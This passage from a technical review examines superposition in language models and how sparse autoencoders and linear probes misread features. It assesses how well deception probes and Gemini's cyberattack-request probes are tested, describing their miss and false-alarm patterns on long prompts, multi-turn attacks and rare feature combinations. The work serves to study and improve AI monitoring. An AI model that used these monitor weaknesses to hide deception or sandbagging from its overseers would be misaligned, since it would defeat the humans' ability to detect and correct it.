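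They also trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on a layer of Inception-v1, an image classifier. A "meaningful fraction" of its latents had a very high overlap with their nearest neighbour, but the SAE may have duplicated features here too, since its training penalty does little to discourage duplicates.

Large negative overlaps also occur. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents with a partner that points almost exactly the opposite way. These pairs resemble the opposed pairs in toy models, but each pair could represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative. An SAE needs two latents for such a quantity because a latent can't have a negative strength.

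### What SAE overlaps can show about the model

The overlaps measured in a model can vary greatly depending on the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 latents for words starting with particular letters, such as "ac", in each of two SAEs for Gemini. Their median overlap was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents, so size may not be the only cause. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), SAEs trained to preserve the model's output usually had directions closer to perpendicular than SAEs trained only to reconstruct its activations.

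Low overlap isn't reliable evidence about the model either. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) examines an SAE with 2,048 latents for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. After training, its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of 0.895 with the random directions they started from, so an overlap histogram close to the random baseline could partly reflect those starting directions. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

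An auditor who finds a close pair could check whether it also appears in SAEs trained from other random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that many latents might not reappear. A pair that appears repeatedly is better evidence about the model, but it isn't conclusive, because feature splitting can also produce the same pair across seeds.

Decoder overlap is also an imperfect measure of cross-talk between an SAE's latent activations, because the encoder can compensate for the overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of only 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions in an SAE for text embeddings. The two directions tended to differ more for latents with close neighbours, as we would expect if the encoder were tilting away from those neighbours.

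In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out a more basic problem with cosines. If we stretched a model's activation space in some directions and adjusted the output weights to compensate, the output would stay the same but the angles between feature directions would change. The normalisation steps in real models prevent us from doing this exactly in most layers. Still, the dot product of a readout with a feature direction is safer to compare, because the stretching and the adjustment cancel and leave it unchanged.

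*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found more near-identical directions among the latents that account for the largest share of activation. Toy models, by contrast, predict that the worst collisions occur among rare features. Feature splitting could explain the difference, since an SAE gains most by dividing features that are often active.

SAEs may also miss the collisions that the toy models predict. As Michaud and colleagues note, SAEs tend to learn features roughly in order of frequency, so a dictionary may omit the rarest ones. It may also merge a rare feature with a close neighbour. If two features have an overlap of 0.95, a single latent pointing along one of them captures about 90% of the other's squared length. A second latent would then improve the reconstruction only slightly, so the closest pair in the model would appear in the dictionary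 as one latent.

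## Do overlaps between unrelated features change what trained models do?

Overlaps between unrelated features change what at least one small language model does. Researchers could measure this model's individual connections, and some of the largest link unrelated items and make its predictions worse, though each does very little harm on average. The evidence from larger models is less direct. One larger model makes somewhat more errors where directions are close, and SAE latents often fire weakly on text that doesn't match their descriptions, but both findings could plausibly have causes other than overlap.

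### Connections that come from sharing dimensions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reinterpret Elhage and colleagues' toy network as a circuit that copies each feature from input to output. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to its own output and 0 to every other output. But the toy network sends all the features through D shared dimensions, so the connection from feature j to output i is fᵢ · fⱼ. Overlapping features are therefore connected, whether or not the connection is useful. Olah and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it exists only because the features share dimensions and is useless or harmful.

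Two networks were trained from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. In both, every feature had a clearly positive connection to its own output. The connections between different features in one network were unrelated to those in the other, as we would expect if they were accidental.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar pattern in two one-layer language models trained on the same data from different seeds. In each model, an SAE latent for Arabic script raised the scores of Arabic characters. The two latents' effects on other tokens were mostly unrelated, and the researchers guessed that interference was the cause.

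In a more complicated toy circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small connections would not cleanly separate the two.

They ask readers to treat all these results with low confidence, like a colleague's preliminary experiments. They also suspect that interference weights matter much less for alignment than useful ones do, but say this needs serious scrutiny. Interference matters either way to someone who relies on a detector, because overlap between unrelated features can cause false alarms.

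### Writing out every connection in a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained language model with one layer, 256 dimensions and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code to predict the next token from a vocabulary of 4,096.

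In the simplest case, a token affects the prediction directly. The current token adds its own vector to the activations, and each possible next token has a readout direction. The dot product of that vector and a readout direction is the connection between the two tokens, which is the rᵢ · fⱼ in the earlier formula for cross-talk. There are about 16.8 million such connections, but the vectors behind them contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each connection separately. Changing one token's vector to make a particular continuation more likely also shifts the scores of many others.

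A token can also affect the prediction through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, or through a block of neurons. Turner and colleagues replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, plus a correction for its errors. They then wrote out all the direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This expanded version produces the same outputs as the original model but has about 331 million connections, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

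They measured two properties of these connections. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a connection that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here w is the size of the connection, s is the strength of its source, and p is the model's probability for the output token. If the source is a token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's outputs with and without the connection. A large connection can have a low score if its source is rare or if the model always gives its target a low probability.

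Helpfulness is the increase in the model's loss when the connection is removed. The loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1% less probability. If a connection's helpfulness is negative, the connection makes the model's predictions worse.

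### What follows "IN"

The best example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model receives as several tokens. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that connection can't have improved any training prediction.

Nothing about the tokens "IN" and "utions" explains such a large connection between them. Turner and colleagues argue that if training could set each connection directly, this one would have no reason to be large. The case is also unusually clean because the inputs and outputs are ordinary tokens, so interpreting them doesn't require trusting an SAE.

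The connection does little damage because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" enough to make that token very unlikely. Suppose a connection adds 3 to the score of a wrong token whose final probability is 0.0001. Removing the connection would reduce the loss on that prediction by about 0.0001 nats. If the token's probability were 0.1, the reduction would be about 0.1 nats, a thousand times as much.

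Training also pushes a wrong token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. Once the rest of the model has made "utions" improbable after "IN", training does almost nothing to fix the connection itself. Similarly, training leaves features close together if they are rarely active on the same input.

The "utions" connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the connections by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible capital-letter continuations.

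The sizes of the connections from the token "IN" roughly follow a normal distribution, and the median size is about a third of the largest. Their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and the median effectiveness is only a ten-thousandth of the largest. A list of the biggest connections is therefore a poor guide to what the model does with this token.

Other latents vary in whether their largest connections are helpful. The largest connections from a latent for Chinese text are helpful and raise the scores of pieces of Chinese characters. A latent for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest connections to Arabic-script tokens, and these connections are useless or harmful. Ranking connections by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones near the top.

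A large connection can also be misleading without being harmful. One latent fires on newline tokens in code, but its largest positive connections come from positions in the text. A second set of connections, through attention, has almost exactly opposite values, so the two sets largely cancel.

### How much harm the connections do

Turner and colleagues compared helpful and harmful connections across the model by sampling 1,111 of them, deliberately including many of the most effective. The connections fall into six families based on where they start and end. In every family, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful connections were mixed together.

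They also removed connections in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model hadn't seen:

| Share of connections removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model has a loss of about 3.38 nats, and most of its connections hardly matter for ordinary text. Removing the smallest connections did much more damage than removing the same number of the least effective ones.

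These results indicate that a trained model contains large connections between unrelated items, and that some of them make its predictions worse. They also indicate that training keeps the most influential connections useful, at least on data like the training data. Turner and colleagues suggest that training creates strong pressure to correct a connection that influences the output, but little pressure to correct one that barely affects it.

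The many small harms might still add up. In a separate random sample of 7,765 connections, about 48% helped on average, 13% had no effect and about 40% did harm. The total benefit from the helpful connections was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. If the sample is representative, the damage across all 331 million connections would be roughly half a nat, compared with the 4.9 nats by which the model beats random guessing. This estimate is rough because the effects of removing connections one at a time don't add up exactly, and some of the small negative values are probably noise.

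The model is also very small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the interference. Measuring helpfulness this way takes too much computation for a large model. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections whose source and target were never active together across millions of tokens. The researchers suggested these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

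### How averages discount rare harm

Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over text, so both give little weight to rare events. Suppose two connections lead to equally plausible outputs, but the first has a source that appears on one token in a million and the second has a source that is always present. The first connection would have to be a thousand times as large as the second to get the same effectiveness score.

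Harm can also be too rare to noticeably affect the average loss. A connection that adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in a billion raises the average by only 5 billionths of a nat. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens, which would probably not include one such case. Their finding that harmful connections have limited effects therefore applies to typical text. It doesn't show how large the effects could be when a rare source and a plausible but wrong target occur together.

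Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure for SAEs that makes the role of frequency explicit. For latents i and j, it is

effective interference = overlap × share of inputs on which both are active × average product of their strengths on those inputs

Two latents might overlap by 0.9 but be active together on only one token in a million, each at strength 5. Their effective interference would be 0.0000225. Two other latents would get the same score if they overlapped by just 0.0225 and were active together on one token in a thousand, each at strength 1. Costa and Tolooshams note this ambiguity and recommend also looking at the three quantities separately.

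They trained several types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 40 active at a time. During training, the squared overlap across the whole dictionary increased, while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. In the most restricted SAEs, where each latent had to read and write along the same direction, training pushed latents apart mainly when they were often active together, as expected from the earlier argument about training.

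With separate encoders, latents that were often active together could keep overlapping decoder directions because their encoders offset the overlap, keeping cross-talk between their readings close to zero. Costa and Tolooshams do not measure how this affects the language model's behaviour. They also note that the sign of interference does not show whether it is good or bad.

### Predicting failures from close directions

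Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether close directions can predict which questions a model will get wrong. They studied questions that require combining two things the model knows. For instance, a model might know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but still fail to give the birth year of the author of *1984*.

They predicted that such failures are more common when the representations of the parts are close. For two parts, they measured closeness by the absolute cosine between the representations. For more than two, they averaged each part's absolute cosines with the others and took the largest average. Importantly, they could calculate this without giving the model the combined question.

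The first experiments used small transformers that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The transformers had between 8 and 64 dimensions, and the training data covered between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Ranking the test commands by closeness identified failures better than a random order in every transformer whose accuracy was between 20% and 99%. But for individual commands, the correlation between closeness and a correct answer was usually weak. Most correlations were between −0.05 and −0.2, and the strongest was −0.28. The correlation mostly held among commands of the same length, so it isn't explained by longer commands being both harder and more crowded.

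The first test on a full language model used Llama-3.2-3B and 26 sets of two-step questions. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. The correlation between closeness and accuracy was −0.855 across groups of questions sorted by closeness, and −0.21 across individual questions.

The results differ because averaging over a group removes most of the other reasons a question might be easy or hard. The group trend is fairly steady, so it would be useful for choosing a set of difficult test questions. But a correlation of −0.21 means closeness accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the model gets an individual question right.

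In the second test, Lu and colleagues asked the same model for facts in ten languages other than English. They represented each fact by the model's activations for the English question, and each language by the main directions of variation in 8,000 samples of its text. They then measured how closely each fact lined up with each language's directions. The table shows six of the languages. Average precision is the typical share of failures found when working down the list of fact-language combinations, starting with the closest. A random order would score about the failure rate.

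| Language | Failure rate | Average precision | Correlation with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 22% | 42% | −0.29 |
| Spanish | 33% | 51% | −0.26 |
| Russian | 33% | 50% | −0.13 |
| Japanese | 61% | 70% | −0.27 |
| Chinese | 59% | 65% | −0.08 |
| Korean | 71% | 77% | −0.09 |

The ranking did better than the failure rate in all ten languages, and by a large margin in Dutch. Lu and colleagues made these comparisons within each language because differences between languages in the amount of training text and similarity to English could otherwise have produced a misleading correlation.

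The two-step result depends heavily on one adjustment. Llama's activations form clusters by prompt type, and these clusters can largely determine the angles between questions. Lu and colleagues therefore subtracted each cluster's average before calculating closeness. Without that step, the correlation for individual questions was +0.18, so close combinations were slightly easier. The adjustment is reasonable, since closeness predicted failure within pairs of clusters even without it. But they identified the clusters by looking at plots, and the result changes sign depending on the adjustment, so it needs independent replication.

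### Does closeness cause the failures?

Closeness might cause the failures, but Lu and colleagues never changed the angle between two representations to see whether the model's accuracy changed.

Overlaps between unrelated features could plausibly change what a trained model does. As described earlier, suitable readouts can separate features even if their directions are close, but a real model's readouts may differ slightly from the ideal ones. Lu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error. This limit is higher when the active features point in similar directions, which allows larger errors but doesn't guarantee them.

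Insufficient training could cause both the closeness and the failures. In the command experiments, transformers that had seen fewer of the possible commands separated concepts less clearly and were less accurate. Something similar could happen within a single model if the concepts it learned poorly are also the ones it represents similarly. Spreading their directions apart without teaching the model anything else might then make little difference.

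The study also isn't a clean test of unrelated features, because the activations for a whole question contain many features, including its topic and wording. "The author of *1984*" and "George Orwell's birth year" are closely related, so their representations could be close for that reason. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between correlated features can improve readings, and Lu and colleagues list this kind of helpful overlap as a question for future work.

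One of their secondary analyses gives some reason to doubt that individual collisions cause the failures. They compared 20 groups of facts in each language, using several measures of closeness between the main directions for the facts and for the language. The smallest absolute cosine between any two directions was significantly related to accuracy in eight of the ten languages, while the largest was not significantly related to it in any. If one badly overlapping pair usually caused the failures, we would expect the largest to be the better predictor. The directions came from a statistical procedure and may not match real features, and 20 groups is a small sample, so this is only weak evidence.

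The causal evidence that overlap can affect outputs is better for cases where someone edits a model's activations. *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* (Gong, Lai and Song, 2025) shows that steering along one feature can raise the output associated with an unrelated feature that overlaps with it. Ordinary inputs may never change activations as much as a deliberate edit does, so we can't infer from this result how often overlap causes errors in normal use.

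A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty that keeps selected pairs of directions apart. If the penalised model made fewer errors only on inputs that combine those pairs, that would be strong evidence that their closeness had caused the extra errors. In the nearest existing experiment, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models around SAEs with an overlap penalty and found that swapping names worked more often. However, they tested deliberate edits, not failures on unedited inputs.

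### Latents that fire weakly on the wrong text

Cross-talk in a detector should mostly produce weak false readings, because small overlaps are far more common than large ones. SAE latents do behave this way. The best measurements come from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which examines latents with unusually simple meanings that a program could check each token against.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in that study, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires. The share is only 25% when the latent is barely active, and 98% when its activation is above 5. Even weak activation is some evidence of Arabic script, since 25% is about 190 times its overall frequency.

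A similar latent in the second model, which was trained with a different random seed, was more accurate at activations between 0 and 1. If the weak readings reflected something meaningful about Arabic text, we would expect both models to have them. The difference suggests that some of the first latent's weak readings are accidents, but we can't tell whether they come from the language model or the SAE.

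Larger models have the same problem. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median text that activates this latent is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list small activations that don't seem interpretable among the flaws of SAEs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found that latents are harder to identify from their descriptions when their activations are low.

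These weak readings hardly matter for some purposes. Most of the Arabic latent's total activation comes from Arabic text, and strong activations have the largest effect on the model's output. An auditor who only needs to catch strong signals can set a threshold that excludes most of the false readings. But an auditor who lowers the threshold to catch weak signs of something like deception will also pick up the unreliable readings.

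Weak readings on unexpected text can have causes other than cross-talk. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) suggests that a model might use a feature's strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present. A latent might also respond weakly to related things, as the Golden Gate latent does to other San Francisco landmarks. In both cases the latent would be measuring something real, and the person using it would be misunderstanding what a weak reading means.

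### Poor descriptions

Researchers usually describe a latent by showing a language model some of the text that activates it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how such choices affect scores for automatic descriptions, the model receives the ten sentences with the highest activations, so it gets weak examples only when there are too few strong ones. If a latent responds to San Francisco landmarks in general but most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, this procedure could easily label it "Golden Gate Bridge", and its activations on other landmarks would then look like false positives.

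The standard way of scoring descriptions doesn't solve this. A language model reads the description and predicts where the latent will fire, and a low score means the predictions were wrong. Paulo and Belrose (2026) explain in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such a score makes it hard to tell whether the latent has no clear meaning or the description is bad.

Even a carefully written test can be wrong. *Towards Monosemanticity* also studied a latent for DNA sequences, which fired on some text that the checking program didn't count as DNA. This was partly because the program missed DNA sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the latent correctly detected.

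Shi and colleagues point out that a latent with an incomplete description can still be useful for detection, even though changing its strength may alter other behaviours. An auditor needs an estimate of how often the latent fires without the property of interest at the threshold they plan to use, and they can't get this from reading its strongest examples.

### Poorly trained SAEs

An SAE can also give wrong readings because it learned the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real activations, even SAEs with random directions or random activation patterns matched fully trained ones on interpretability, so a latent that looks sensible in its top examples may have little to do with any feature of the model.

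Earlier experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that wrong sparsity settings can produce false readings even when the true features don't overlap. When they repeated their small experiment with slight overlaps, the SAE made the same kind of mistake, and the overlap only made the pattern noisier. In that experiment, at least, superposition was mostly not the cause of the false readings.

Some language models also have a few extremely large activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the total variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs reconstruct this direction from a different set of latents in each training run. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When they removed the direction before training the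 SAEs and added it back afterwards, the share of top latents with a match in the affected models rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that many latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens reflect real signals in the model rather than training faults, even though they seem too common to have a specific meaning. Superposition can prevent latents from firing as well as cause them to fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) attributes some latents that have no effect to pairs of features with opposite directions, combined with an encoder that lets through only positive values.

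*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the more basic objection that an SAE can describe the activations accurately with features the model doesn't use. For example, if an SAE divides a smooth curve among many latents, the question of which feature interfered with one of them might have no clear answer.

A researcher would have to trace a particular false reading to other active features to show that cross-talk caused it. Suppose a latent reads 0.4 above its threshold on an unrelated text, and another feature is active there at strength 8. If the dot product of the latent's encoder with that feature's direction is 0.05, the feature contributes 0.4, which is enough to explain the reading. Removing the feature should then stop the latent from firing, and the latent should also fire on other texts where the feature is equally strong. The measurements of the Arabic and Golden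 Gate latents show that weak readings are often wrong or hard to interpret, but they don't include this test, so they don't show how many of those readings come from overlap.

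## Are detectors of safety-relevant features tested on rare combinations?

Detectors of safety-relevant features are probably not often tested on rare combinations. A random test is unlikely to include any particular rare combination. In the best-documented studies, researchers chose the harder test cases by their meaning, without measuring which feature directions overlap. Those cases still exposed many errors, but most have simpler explanations than overlap.

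### What a random test is likely to include

If two features are independent and each is active on one token in 10,000, both are active on one token in 100 million. A test on a million random tokens has a 99% chance of containing no such token, so a detector that failed on this combination every time would almost certainly pass. A service that processes a trillion tokens would encounter the combination about 10,000 times.

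A test without failures does put a limit on the failure rate. If a detector fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes on n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about

3/n

This is the rule of three. After a million tokens without a failure, the failure rate could still be three in a million, or 3 million failures in a trillion tokens. A test would need about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including the combination above at least once.

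The rule assumes the test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in actual use. Tokens from one document share a topic and style, so a million tokens from 1,000 documents provide much less evidence than a million independent ones. The limit also doesn't apply to a new language or to much longer conversations.

Misses are harder to find this way than false alarms. In the earlier example, a strong B can set off the detector for A by itself, and a million tokens would contain B about 100 times. A miss requires both features to be active. Testers can collect examples of A instead of waiting for A to turn up, but if the features are independent, B is active in only one of every 10,000 examples. A test with 1,000 examples of A then has a 90% chance of never including B, and testers would need about 30,000 examples for a 95% chance of including it.

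Related features can co-occur more or less often than they would if they were independent. If A is active on one token in 10,000 and B is active on 10% of those tokens, both are active on one token in 100,000, or about ten times in a million-token test. Other pairs never co-occur. Training mostly separates features that often interfere with each other, so the worst overlaps are more likely in pairs that a random test rarely includes.

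### Deception probes on honest text

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception in Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained one probe on facts that the model was told to complete either honestly or deceptively, and another on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both probes on text that resembles deception but isn't meant to deceive anyone. In one set of examples, the model plays "wrong answers only", so the user expects a false answer. In another, it plays an actor who recites a student's made-up excuse. All the examples are honest by the researchers' definition, so any alarm is a false positive.

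Both probes had false-alarm rates between 87% and 100% on sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals and recited lines. The rates were below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a lie that someone else had told, or played a visiting alien describing Earth. The probes differed most when the model spoke as a medieval peasant. The role-play probe raised a false alarm on 96% of these responses and the other probe on 4%.

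Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or deception as a topic, and can't distinguish lies from scripted lines. That seems right for the recited lines and the sarcasm. The lower rates are harder to interpret. In the paper's sample response, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so this set may contain fewer falsehoods. The test also averaged the probe's readings over the whole response, whereas the training data for the fact-completion probe left out the end of each fact. A higher threshold might reduce the false alarms but cause more misses. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other probes or models.

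These false alarms are weak evidence of overlap between features, because the probe's training data could also cause them. If deceptive training examples usually contain false statements, a probe can reduce its training error by measuring falsehood as well as deception. Its readout direction would then have a large dot product with the direction for falsehood, even if the model's own directions for deception and falsehood were perpendicular. Adding false statements made in good faith to the training data might fix this.

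Probes for concepts other than deception can have the same problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary probes for a concept with probes deliberately trained on features that accompany it. The ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

Newer work on deception uses more varied tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) evaluates probes on ten datasets that include role-play, dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). It groups the data by type of deception and by semantic category. This helps show which kinds of deception a probe misses, but a probe could do well in every category and still fail when an unrelated feature is active.

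Many of these datasets are also small. According to Gupta and colleagues, deception studies, including the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, often use only a few hundred examples. Even if a probe caught all of 300 deceptive responses, its miss rate could be as high as 1%. An independent feature active in one response in 10,000 would have a 97% chance of being absent from all 300.

Label errors make low failure rates even harder to measure. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a 150-scenario benchmark whose creators report 97.1% agreement with human judges. In 27 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed to know to be deceptive. In one, the model had to present a donation certificate for a tax audit but wasn't told that the donation hadn't happened. When labels are this unreliable, a tester can't tell a failure rate of one in 1,000 from zero.

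### Probes for cyberattack requests

The most detailed public test of a detector for a deployed model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

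They built several kinds of test set. Some contain ordinary traffic, to measure how often a probe flags requests that have nothing to do with security. Others contain "hard negatives", which are legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach worked. The rest contain attack requests in a short prompt, spread over a conversation, or placed next to a very large amount of code. The test data deliberately differ from the training data. For example, the ordinary traffic in the test sets comes from a different Google product.

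The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests. The averaging probe takes the mean of a linear reading over all tokens. The maximum probe uses the highest readings anywhere in the prompt. The selected probe, chosen for further experiments, averages the readings over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Maximum probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
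|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 82.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | 11.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Hard negatives, conversations | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Misses* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over a conversation | 63.3% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
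| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The averaging probe found most attacks in short prompts but missed almost all of those in long prompts, because averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilutes the signal from a brief harmful request. The maximum probe found all the attacks in long prompts but also flagged most harmless long prompts.

Length has this effect because, when the score is a maximum over tokens, any single token can cause an error. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the size of most of the long prompts in this test, would set off the probe 59% of the time. The same problem could affect Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which flagged transcripts by the highest value that a latent reached. The 99th percentile of a calibration set is a safe cut-off only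 if the calibration transcripts are about as long as the ones under review.

Some of the test sets are too small for precise estimates. Another probe in the study, which uses attention to weight the tokens, had no false alarms on 812 ordinary long prompts. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.37%, or 3,700 per million prompts. It also missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, so the lack of false alarms isn't very reassuring. The rates for conversational hard negatives are consistent with a test set of only 61 examples. At that size, the selected probe's rate of 11.5% means seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%.

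The study's summary score hides some of these differences. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when choosing thresholds, which makes sense for a service where almost all requests are harmless. The selected probe misses more than a quarter of the attacks that develop over a conversation, yet its overall weighted error is 2.64%.

### Choosing hard cases by meaning

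Honest falsehoods and legitimate security questions are good test cases because a person can see how a detector might confuse them with its target. Such cases should catch many close pairs with related meanings, such as "deception" and "persuasion", but nobody would think to write a test for a close pair with unrelated meanings. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues chose test cases by the overlap between feature directions. The closest precedent is Lu and colleagues' earlier experiment, which used closeness to predict which questions a model would get wrong, but it tested the model's answers, not a detector.

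Testing on random traffic can make up for some of this. Google's test included 33,132 ordinary short prompts, so an unrelated feature that is active in one prompt in 10,000 would probably appear about three times. If it set off the selected probe each time, it would cause about three of the roughly 230 false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate of 0.7% would barely change, so someone would have to read the individual cases to notice a pattern.

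A miss would be harder to find, because there is about a 91% chance that none of the roughly 900 short attacks in the test contains the unrelated feature. There would also be a 73% chance that none of the 3,175 training prompts contains it, in which case training could not have taught the probe to ignore it.

Google's system can also send a prompt to a language model for the decision when the probe's score falls between a lower and an upper threshold. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. This would help with weak cross-talk, which leaves the score near the boundary. It would not help if a collision pushed the score of a real attack below the lower threshold, because the system would then accept the prompt without sending it to the language model.

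For now, such rare collisions are unlikely to be the main weakness of these probes. A combination that occurs in one attack in 10,000 can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate, while the selected probe misses 8.6% of ordinary short attacks. A developer who wants to stop as many attacks as possible should work on the common failures first. Rare failures matter more to an auditor who wants to conclude from a low probe reading that a model did not intend to deceive, because that conclusion is about a single case.

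### Why a near-perfect score can mislead

SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, allows a more exact check because its true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using 2 million inputs for training and testing. Their two summary scores give quite different impressions.

The mean AUC is 0.9999. AUC is the chance that a random input with the feature gets a higher reading than a random input without it. The mean F1 score is 0.974. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the probe detects:

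F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probes have a mean precision of 0.980 and a mean recall of 0.968, so about 2% of alarms are false and about 3% of occurrences go undetected.

AUC doesn't depend on how common a feature is, which makes it misleading for rare features. Suppose only one input in a set of a million contains the feature. With an AUC of 0.9999, we would still expect about 100 of the other inputs to score higher than that one. A reviewer who started with the highest-scoring input and worked down would typically read many irrelevant inputs before reaching it.

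Precision depends on how often the feature occurs. Judging from the benchmark's averages, a typical probed feature is active on about one input in 250, and its probe raises a false alarm on about 0.008% of inputs without the feature. The next table holds that false-alarm rate and a recall of 97% fixed as the feature becomes rarer.

| Inputs with the feature | AUC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
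| 1 in 250 | 0.9999 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 0.9999 | 33% | 0.49 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 1.2% | 0.02 |

Raising the threshold for a rarer feature would improve precision but lower recall. Ordinary accuracy is even less informative than AUC for rare features. The probes have a mean accuracy of 0.9998, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.999999 on a feature that appears once in a million inputs.

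SAE latents did worse than the probes. The best were those of the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct activations with small groups of its latents as well as with all of them. They reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers tuned a threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing whenever it was above zero. But the scoring also favours the SAEs, because it leaves out features that have no matching latent. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, and each latent counts only towards the feature it matches best, so at least three quarters of the features are left out.

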